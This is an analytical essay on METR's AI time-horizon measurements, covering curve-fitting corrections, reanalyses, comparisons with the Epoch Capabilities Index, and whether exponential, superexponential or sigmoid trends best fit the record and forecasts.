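The second revision, in March, corrected a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. The fitting software had included a penalty for steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This has little effect on a model's estimated horizon if it lies near the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. But Opus 4.6's horizon lies near the long end, so its curve depends mostly on shorter tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, and lowered the horizons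 of recent models by up to 20%.

A small change in the curve's steepness can move the 50% horizon by hours. On the corrected curve, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If the curve were 10% less steep and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 50% horizon would be 15.5 hours. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon, so the mistake made growth look slightly faster than it was.

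A model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve, because the fitted curve becomes steeper. In the March analysis for METR, Alexander Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless it slopes gently, and a gentle slope puts the 50% point further out.

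Barry also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The task lengths are also uncertain. He estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

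To see by how much, he added artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, or 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. He is very unsure of these numbers, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The drop from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at four months per doubling, and the lower figure is still just inside the published interval. Most of the changes he tried lowered the 50% horizon, so the published figure for a model this close to the end of the suite is more likely too high than too low.

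### Which errors cancel?

Some of these errors cancel out when a forecaster compares two models. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The error would matter only when the forecaster compared a horizon with a fixed target, such as a working month.

When two models are compared, errors that grow with a model's strength cancel only if the models are similarly strong. The penalty for steep curves, the noise in the longest tasks and the choice of curve all affect Opus 4.6 far more than GPT-4, so they distort the slope between the two. The choice of tasks can also distort the slope. The January revision lowered the GPT-4 figures and raised the later ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

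Comparing two models' scores does not remove errors particular to one model, such as those from cheating, a special talent for optimisation or a better fit with one piece of test software. A longer gap between two models makes the predictions of fast and slow progress easier to tell apart, but METR then measures the models with different parts of its suite, so fewer of the errors in their scores cancel.

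### An independent reanalysis

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Their main statistical model gives each task a hidden difficulty θ, which depends on human time through a flexible curve, on the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and on chance. An AI with ability α then succeeds with probability p, where

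log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − βθ

and β is the same for every AI.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their model with a version of METR's method in which all AIs share one steepness. Barry had found that this version predicted unseen tasks best. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared-steepness version beat METR's standard method on 11 measures, and Nguyen and Fithian's model had a better average score than the shared-steepness version on all 12. Much of that gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

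The new model does better there because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, requires a much larger gain. The AIs with horizons in this range are mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

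Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's ability α, suitably rescaled, instead of its horizon, they got almost exactly METR's published values (R² = 0.996). But they question whether every doubling of the horizon means the same thing. The roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue if METR extends its suite to tasks longer than 30 hours. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with human time, a modest improvement in ability would make horizons leap, and forecasters would probably interpret the leap as an acceleration.

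### Other measures, other verdicts

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, the record score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no natural meaning, but the index is more precise than METR's horizon. Its 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4, a width equal to about five months of progress at the current rate.

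The two measures agree fairly well on the overall pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

METR's time horizons and the ECI agree less about individual models. Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put it on or slightly below the trend at 80%. It scored 155.0 on the ECI, two months behind the trend, which was then at 157.1. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same day as Opus 4.6, scored higher on the ECI. But METR measured a shorter time horizon for it than for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, whose horizon was only half that of Opus 4.6.

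Claude Mythos Preview caused a bigger disagreement. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the general public. A four-month doubling time from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes predicts about 14 hours for that date, and a seven-month doubling time predicts about 8 hours. The 14-hour prediction is well within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, while the 8-hour prediction is just below it. METR had also tested an early version of the model. Barry notes that this version seems to have been considerably less capable than the one Anthropic launched, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used it for its first results.

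Epoch's table has no entry for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks. Its chart shows roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain that much, so this was a sharp break from the company's own trend. Mythos Preview was much closer to the industry-wide trend, which Epoch puts at 159.6 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 156.7 to 164.2 for the next record model. Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6 is about two points lower than Epoch's, but adding two points to Mythos Preview's score would give 163, which is still inside that interval. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about language models, called Mythos Preview not far off trend on the ECI. Both descriptions can be right because Anthropic's public models had been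 behind the industry trend, and Mythos Preview caught up with it or slightly overtook it.

Mythos Preview was above trend on AISI's cyber tasks. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI judged it the best model yet on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and it seemed about as good as Mythos at carrying out an attack, or slightly worse. Yet its ECI was 158.7, which is 1.5 points below trend, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, which is 1.5 points above. AISI's result is the most relevant of these for forecasting when AI will be able to break into networks. It is weaker evidence about when AI will automate coding, because a model can be especially good at hacking without being equally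 good at the rest of software engineering.

AI looks least capable when measured on work inside AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on real research tasks of different lengths, covering January to July. Naam read them as flat. OpenAI extended the series in November, and he found that the 80% horizon had grown from June to October, but far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He puts that horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He puts the equivalent at Google at about nine minutes. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

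Part of this gap comes from a difference in definition. METR times people who are new to a task, and on its own software it found a 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and maintainers. Adjusting for that difference would reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to between about two and seven. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, so the slow growth is the more important part of Naam's case. The evidence for slow growth covers only a few months, and OpenAI changed its method between the two publications. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold the success rate down even while the models got better. Still, OpenAI's figures are the only ones here that come from the work whose automation people are trying to forecast. A full year of slow growth in them would be a good reason to trust benchmark trends less.

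### Release dates and capability dates

All these comparisons place a model at its release date, although the company may have had it for months. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, before the 9 July release date that Epoch lists. METR's policy is to publish a horizon only once a model is public, so models that companies keep private do not appear on the chart.

A model's name can also mislead. One commenter guessed from GPT-5's price and speed that it was only about as large as GPT-4.1. The name GPT-5.5 covers models of very different strength. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, an ECI of 143.6, which is 15 points below GPT-5.5 and a level the trend had reached in February 2025.

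A constant delay between internal and public use would not change the slope of the trend. It would only make the public line late, and a four-month delay at a four-month doubling time would put the public one doubling behind the company. The blogger titotal has pointed out that a shrinking delay makes the public trend look steeper than the real one. If the delay changes at a steady rate, then

public doubling time = internal doubling time × (1 + change in delay per month)

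Suppose the time horizons of a company's models double every four months, and over two years the company cuts its release delay from six months to two. Six doublings that took 24 months inside the company then reach the public in 20, so the public doubling time is 3.3 months. Once the delay stops shrinking, the public doubling time returns to four months, and outsiders see a slowdown even though internal progress has continued at the same pace. A growing delay makes public progress look slower and can hide a real acceleration.

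Something like the second case may have happened at Anthropic. In autumn 2026, METR used internal information to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress. In thezvi's view, the scores of recent internal models rule out that explanation, and they raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The evidence comes from one company's own index, and Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Outside forecasters cannot check how much of the difference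 comes from faster research and how much from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

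## Which curves fit the record, and when do they part?

A forecaster has to decide which models to include before extending a trend in time horizons. In METR's January 2026 figures, changing only the starting year of the fit from 2019 to 2023 shortens the doubling time of the 50% horizon from 196 days to 131, and starting in 2024 shortens it to 89.

A week after METR published these figures, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and two months later it launched Claude Mythos Preview. The table starts from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 and uses each rate to project forward to those two dates.

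| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Horizon on 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 407 min | 504 min |
| 2023 | 131 days | 561 min | 776 min |
| 2024 | 89 days | 890 min | 1,430 min |
| METR's estimate | | 719 min (Opus 4.6) | 1,044 min (early Mythos Preview) |

METR reports the Mythos figure only as at least 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which uses METR's data file, gives the underlying estimate of 17.4 hours.

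Opus 4.6 was 1.75 doublings above GPT-5, or one doubling every 104 days. But of METR's two figures, only the one for Opus 4.6 includes the March 2026 correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports reductions of up to 20% for recent models. If GPT-5's figure should also fall by 20%, the doubling time drops to 88 days. The uncorrected figures for both models give 90 days. The true doubling time is probably between 88 and 104 days, closer to the recent trend than to the long-term one.

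But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to rule out any of the three rates. Even the 196-day prediction of 6.8 hours falls inside it.

The doubling times are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the fit since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and it gives no interval for the fit since 2024, which was 109 days on the old tasks. The fit since 2019 combines scores from the old and new tasks, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new ones.

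*The Customer Is the Builder* shows how much the forecast dates depend on the fit's starting year. With its own fit to data since 2023, which has a doubling time of 129 days, the 50% horizon reaches a working week in December 2026 and a working month in September 2027. With the fit since 2019, those dates become November 2027 and November 2028. The 80% horizon reaches a working year in January 2030 with the 2023 fit and in August 2032 with the 2019 fit.

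The line's starting point also matters. A forecaster who starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours and uses the 196-day doubling time reaches a working month in February 2028, nine months earlier than the fitted line with about the same slope. The newest models are well above a line fitted to models since 2019, and restarting from one of them assumes that this lead is permanent.

### Why a later start gives a faster trend

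The later the fit starts, the shorter the estimated doubling time. If horizons had grown at a constant rate since 2019, the starting year would change the estimate only by chance. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-5 came out, takes this pattern as a hint that growth is faster than exponential. The rate could also have changed once, in late 2024, around the time of OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Or reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost.

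Part of the pattern might come from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises. The leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, which would make the trend since 2023 look steeper. This does not explain the most recent growth, all of which was above that range. The horizon doubled about every 97 days between February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, and a year later, when Opus 4.6 reached 719.

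### A curve whose doublings get shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for *AI 2027* gave a large share of its probability to one particular kind of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction a less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, the next takes T₀(1 − a), the one after that T₀(1 − a)², and so on. Adding these up gives the time needed for n doublings:

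t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n and substituting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a × t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative because ln(1 − a) is negative. As t approaches T₀/a, the bracket approaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

The forecast used a starting 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and a = 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This calculation leaves out the extra acceleration the forecasters expected from AI helping with AI research, which they added to all their curves, including the exponential one.

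| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 min | 38 min | 0.02 |
| 12 | 95 min | 115 min | 0.28 |
| 18 | 4 h | 7.2 h | 0.85 |
| 24 | 10 h | 38 h | 1.9 |
| 36 | 64 h | 9,900 h | 7.3 |

For the first year, the two curves are too close together to distinguish with METR's measurements. With a measurement error of half a doubling, a score exactly on the superexponential curve after 12 months favours it over the exponential by less than 1.2 to 1. The evidence is even weaker if the current doubling time is uncertain, because an exponential that doubles every 4.1 months instead of every 4.5 also reaches 115 minutes after a year.

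*The Customer Is the Builder* reports that in April 2026, a year after the forecast, the last model in METR's series had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. That is above both curves by more than the gap between them, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.3 months would also pass through this point, so the result is better evidence that the 4.5-month doubling time was too long than that doublings are getting shorter.

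Older models separate the curves more clearly. Extended back from April 2025, the 4.5-month exponential gives GPT-3 (May 2020) a horizon of about an eighth of a second. The superexponential curve gives about 4 seconds, and METR's data give about 2. But an exponential with a seven-month doubling time also comes close, at about 3 seconds. GPT-3 therefore shows that horizons have not doubled every 4.5 months since 2020, but it doesn't show whether the rate rose gradually or all at once. Lifland and Kokotajlo also give little weight to models this old, because METR tested them on a separate set of very short tasks.

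In a June 2025 critique of the forecast, titotal noticed that, oddly, the date at which the formula's horizon becomes infinite depends on T₀ and a, but not on H₀. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the formula could still reach the requirement within 45 months.

Lifland replied that the length of a doubling should depend on how capable AI already is rather than the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. With a starting horizon of one millisecond, which is 19.8 doublings short of 15 minutes, the first doubling would take about three years. By the same reasoning, if the best model's horizon after a year had been 58 minutes instead of 115, forecasters should have moved the whole curve 3.7 months later, including the date at which the horizon becomes infinite.

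The formula is also a special case of the curve in the *Hyperbolic trend* post, H = C / (t_S − t)^q, where t_S is the date when the horizon becomes infinite. With a = 0.1, q is 6.58. If t_S is far away and q is large, this curve looks almost the same as an exponential over any short period, so its fit to METR's data is weak evidence that such a date exists.

### Similar fits, different futures

titotal made this point by fitting two curves with three free parameters each to METR's data. One was the superexponential formula, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", adds a term in the square of time to the exponent, so its growth speeds up but the horizon never becomes infinite. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on the superexponential curve and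 a few months on the other.

The critique ends with six curves, each with a story about why some of the data should count more than the rest. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches the horizon required for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic puts at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years.

| Curve | Reasoning | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
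| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's median inputs, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The 2024–25 rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal didn't endorse any of them, and chose the 10-hour ceiling arbitrarily. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog. They disagreed about what to do next. titotal thought such models too weak to base life decisions on, while they argued that people deciding whether to start law school, for example, have to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

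Measurements since then have made the two fastest curves look wrong. The best 80% horizon in METR's series in April 2026 was 3.1 hours, more than six doublings short of Jurkovic's requirement of about 250 working hours. The other four curves are harder to dismiss, and even the last-gasp curve is still possible because 3.1 hours is well below its ceiling.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post (early 2026), compares the curves more formally. It fits tasks, models and the trend over time together, and tries four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic curve, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off. All four predict observations left out of the fit almost equally well.

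The forecasts differ more at longer horizons. The 50% horizon reaches a month in September 2028 on the straight line, January 2028 on the power law and November 2027 on the quadratic curve. For a horizon of 125 years, the average dates are July 2032, June 2030 and December 2029. The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon. These dates are probably less certain than the post's intervals suggest, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact.

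The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates, and METR's data barely changed it, so the data contained essentially no information about when, or whether, horizons would become infinite.

A METR researcher replied that the post left out models from before the new task suite, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the full period since 2019. The author added the older models, and the four shapes still scored about equally well. The older data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. The author wanted to try two straight lines that meet around the release of o1, but didn't. That fit is the obvious one to add, because a one-off change of rate is the main alternative to steady acceleration.

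### Why doublings might get shorter

With so little to learn from the fits, the case for superexponential growth relies mainly on two arguments about what a long task is.

One argument for eventual superexponential growth starts from an AI that is better than any human at coding tasks of every length. This AI would probably succeed at any task METR chose, however long it took people, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

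The argument depends on measuring tasks in human time. Under METR's definition, an AI has to do only what humans can do, and some AI might manage all of it, which would make its horizon infinite. Some people object that no AI could have an infinite horizon because a harder task always exists. They would be right if length measured difficulty or the number of steps in a task.

A more serious objection is that METR requires a fixed success rate. If an AI's chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 80%, even if the AI is far better than people at every length. METR's human testers also fail more often on longer tasks. Lifland answers by imagining human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal. They could try a task 100 times in the time allowed, so a 1.6% chance per attempt would give them an 80% chance of success overall. This requires that they can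 recognise a correct solution and that their attempts are independent. Repeated attempts by today's AIs at a METR task usually end the same way, so they are far from independent.

Comparing AI with the actual success rates of human testers would avoid the problem, because an AI that matched people at every task length would then have an infinite horizon by definition. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes such a measure and estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI will reach human level on it in roughly 2026 or 2027. It also says the superexponential claim is not yet well supported for METR's own measure.

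The other argument is that longer tasks depend more on skills they have in common. To go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge, and knowing one programming library doesn't help much with another. Going from one year to two mostly requires getting better at planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes. Almost any long project uses these skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. The *AI 2027* forecast suggested that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Both steps are roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so this matches a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

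titotal was doubtful, especially for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has many tutorials for short jobs and very few complete records of projects that lasted a year. A beginner may get through a week's work by copying and adapting code, while a year-long project usually needs someone with experience. If AI companies have to train models on long tasks before the models can do them, each doubling could become harder, since long tasks cost more to create and take longer to run.

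Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Even if Lifland is right, the current data may not be able to show it. Based on his own coding, he suspects that doublings become substantially easier at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and he thinks the formula is too aggressive at short horizons. METR's tasks are much shorter, so a lack of acceleration among them would be little evidence against his view, and the apparent acceleration in 2024 and 2025 isn't strong evidence for it. He and Kokotajlo accept this, and say they rely much more on the conceptual arguments than on the recent speed-up.

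The resulting dates depend heavily on a number that forecasters have to choose because nobody can measure it yet. In the AI Futures Project's later model, d is the difficulty of each doubling relative to the previous one, so d = 0.9 is much like a = 0.1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from the default 0.92 to 1, which gives plain exponential growth, moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With inputs chosen to reproduce *AI 2027*, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

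### Why growth might slow

The main argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total computing budget. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computing on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase lengthens horizons by a similar amount, progress will be fast while reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, then slow as reinforcement learning becomes limited by the growth of the whole budget. That growth may slow too, since at the current pace the largest projects would cost trillions of dollars after about 2030.

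A slowdown of this kind would leave the earlier gains in place. If horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they double 3.4 extra times and end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend. If growth then returned to seven months per doubling, AI would stay two years ahead of that trend. A forecaster who expects this should keep the higher starting point and use the slower rate from now on, as in the calculation that started from Opus 4.6 and reached a horizon of one working month in February 2028.

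So far METR's figures show little sign of a return to the old rate of one doubling every 196 days. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, they doubled every 106 days on average, a little slower than the 89-day trend since 2024. The forecast that reinforcement learning would start to run out in 2026 or 2027 can't be fairly tested yet, because the series stops in April 2026.

A stronger claim is that horizons are following a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and will level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had earlier fitted the same kind of curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

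Much of the difference comes from how each group measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a model that is 20% off counts the same whether its horizon is two minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. On that measure their sigmoid has an error of 27 and METR's exponential 340, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. Their result for a more flexible exponential model is another reason for caution. Its error was 2,875, even though it includes a plain exponential as a limiting case, and a more flexible curve can't fit worse than a special case of itself unless the fitting procedure minimises something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and describe their work as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal.

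titotal ran into a similar problem with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The *AI 2027* forecasters had drawn an S-curve through its scores after assuming a ceiling well above the best human. When titotal let the fitting software choose the ceiling, it came out only slightly above the scores that AI had already reached. titotal did not believe that result, and used it to show that nobody can locate the top of an S-curve from data collected before growth has clearly slowed.

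Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and the benefit from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview came out, and reasoning does so in June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then slows as each component levels off, and finally stops growing. In this account, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate technologies, each taking over as gains from the last one levelled off, and it will continue only if someone finds another technology as useful as reasoning.

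That is a fair description of how many technologies improve, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field. Someone who accepts their whole account but expects a breakthrough every couple of years would still extend METR's straight line.

### Checking the curves on later models

None of these comparisons tests a forecast. Ge and colleagues judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian held back some tasks, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* held back some observations. Neither held back the most recent models, so a curve could do well in these tests by filling gaps in past data and still be wrong about next year.

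*The Customer Is the Builder* does run such a test. It fits a straight line to leading models released in 2023 and 2024, and compares the line with the next eight leading models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted. The median was 3.6 times the prediction, or 1.85 doublings.

The eight results above the line are not independent, because if the original slope was too shallow, every later model was likely to land above it. The slope depended on an unusually slow period, in which METR's horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o 14 months later. The test is good evidence that horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. It does not favour the superexponential curve over a faster exponential, because a single change of rate and a steady acceleration would both produce that result.

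The simple sigmoid did worse. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was between o3's and GPT-5's, which implies a ceiling of 3 to 4.6 hours on METR's old figures, or 4 to 7 hours on the revised ones. Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, had a horizon of 12 hours. Its interval begins at 5 hours, so that result alone left some doubt. The interval for Mythos Preview begins at 8.5 hours, above even the 7-hour ceiling.

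METR's data don't rule out the model with separate base and reasoning curves, because it gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and METR's last point is from April. METR also published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but they were so far apart that they would fit almost any curve. Epoch AI's index, which covers newer models, was still rising at its usual rate in September. This is some evidence against an early plateau, but an index that combines many benchmarks could keep rising for a while after progress on long coding tasks had slowed.

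## How does the choice of reference curve change the strength of the evidence?

Several curves fit METR's record about equally well, so a new score will usually be close to some of them and far from others. When a score is far from a curve, how much forecasters should change their timeline forecast depends on how likely they thought that curve was and on what the other curves predicted for the same model.

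### Five kinds of reference trajectory

People compare new models with at least five kinds of curve, which can look exactly alike on a chart.

| Reference trajectory | Where it comes from | What a score well below it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend | A line through past scores | Progress has slowed, or this model is weak for its date. The milestone date changes only for someone who was relying on the trend. |
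| Central trajectory | The middle of the range that a forecaster expects | The forecaster expected too much and should probably move the date later. |
| Conditional path | The scores a forecaster would expect if the milestone arrived on a particular early date | That early date has become less likely. |
| Fringe trajectory | A path near the edge of the expected range | Very little, if it lies at the fast edge, because the forecaster already expected slower progress. |
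| Illustrative curve | A line that someone drew to convey an idea or a story | Nothing about the forecast, until someone works out where the line lies among the paths the forecaster expects. |

A curve can be typical under one assumption and extreme without it. Suppose a forecaster whose median date for a milestone is 2036 publishes the scores she would expect if it arrived in 2030. Her curve is typical of the paths that reach the milestone by 2030, but it lies near the edge of all the paths she thinks possible. It isn't her prediction, because it assumes the milestone arrives in 2030.

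*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes one way to find such a path. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times and keeps only the runs that reach the milestone in a chosen month. It then measures how far each of these runs lies from the others on a logarithmic scale and picks the one with the smallest total distance. The result is a central trajectory if the chosen month is the median of the whole forecast, or a conditional path if it is an early month.

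### One score against three curves

Suppose a forecaster considers three curves (fast, central and slow) and estimates the chance that AI reaches the milestone by 2030 under each. A new model then gets a time horizon of 100 minutes, with a standard error of half a doubling.

| Curve | Probability before | Chance of the milestone by 2030 | Predicted horizon | Position of the score | Relative likelihood | Probability after |
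|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 80% | 200 min | 2 standard errors below | 0.135 | 1.7% |
| Central | 60% | 20% | 119 min | 0.5 below | 0.882 | 65.5% |
| Slow | 30% | 2% | 84 min | 0.5 above | 0.882 | 32.8% |

The relative likelihood is exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the score and the curve in standard errors. Multiplying each curve's likelihood by its probability before the release gives 0.0135, 0.529 and 0.265. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.808, gives the last column.

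The chance of the milestone by 2030 is the average over the three curves, weighted by their probabilities:

before: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 20.6%

after: 0.017 × 0.80 + 0.655 × 0.20 + 0.328 × 0.02 = 15.1%

The new model has half the horizon that the fast curve predicted, which cuts that curve's probability by five-sixths but lowers the forecast for 2030 by only five and a half percentage points. Ruling out the fast curve completely would still leave a 14% chance from the other two curves, so if the next model also lands far below the fast curve, the forecast will fall by at most about one more point.

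The same score would change the forecast much more for someone who had put 60% on the fast curve, 30% on the central one and 10% on the slow one. Their chance of the milestone by 2030 would drop from 54% to 28%. The two forecasters could agree about the measurement, the curves and the statistics, and still be right to change their forecasts by very different amounts.

A result that matches a curve the forecaster thought unlikely changes the forecast more than a result that misses it, because the match is more surprising. If the new model had scored the 200 minutes that the fast curve predicted, the first forecaster's probability for 2030 would have risen from 21% to 39%.

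The fast curve now has less than a 5% chance of being right, but only because it started at 10%. A miss of two standard errors is roughly the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, but it doesn't by itself make the hypothesis less than 5% likely. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* gives exp(−z²/2) as the smallest possible likelihood ratio for the hypothesis under test, whatever the alternative. At two standard errors this is 1 to 7.4, so even a rival that predicted the score exactly could gain no more than 7.4 to 1 on the fast curve. The central and slow curves each gain 6.5 to 1 over it.

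If the rival predicts nearly the same thing, the gain is much smaller. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* has an extreme example, in which one hypothesis assigns a normally distributed quantity a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 1.1. An observation of 1.96 is just significant at the 5% level against the first hypothesis, but it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1 because it would be almost as surprising under the second.

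### Paths that assume an early date

AI could reach the milestone early along more than one curve. The first forecaster gave a 20.6% chance of reaching it by 2030, with 8 points from the fast curve and 12 from the central one. So if AI does reach the milestone by 2030, it is more likely to have followed the central curve, which the new model missed only slightly.

The score's relative likelihood is 0.59 when averaged over all the ways of reaching the milestone by 2030, and 0.86 when averaged over all the ways of not reaching it. The score therefore counts against reaching the milestone by 2030 by only 1.5 to 1, although it counts against the fast curve by 6.5 to 1. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* describes a convention that treats a ratio above 3 as substantial evidence and one between 1/3 and 3 as weak. By that convention, the score is substantial evidence against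 the fast curve but only weak evidence against the 2030 date.

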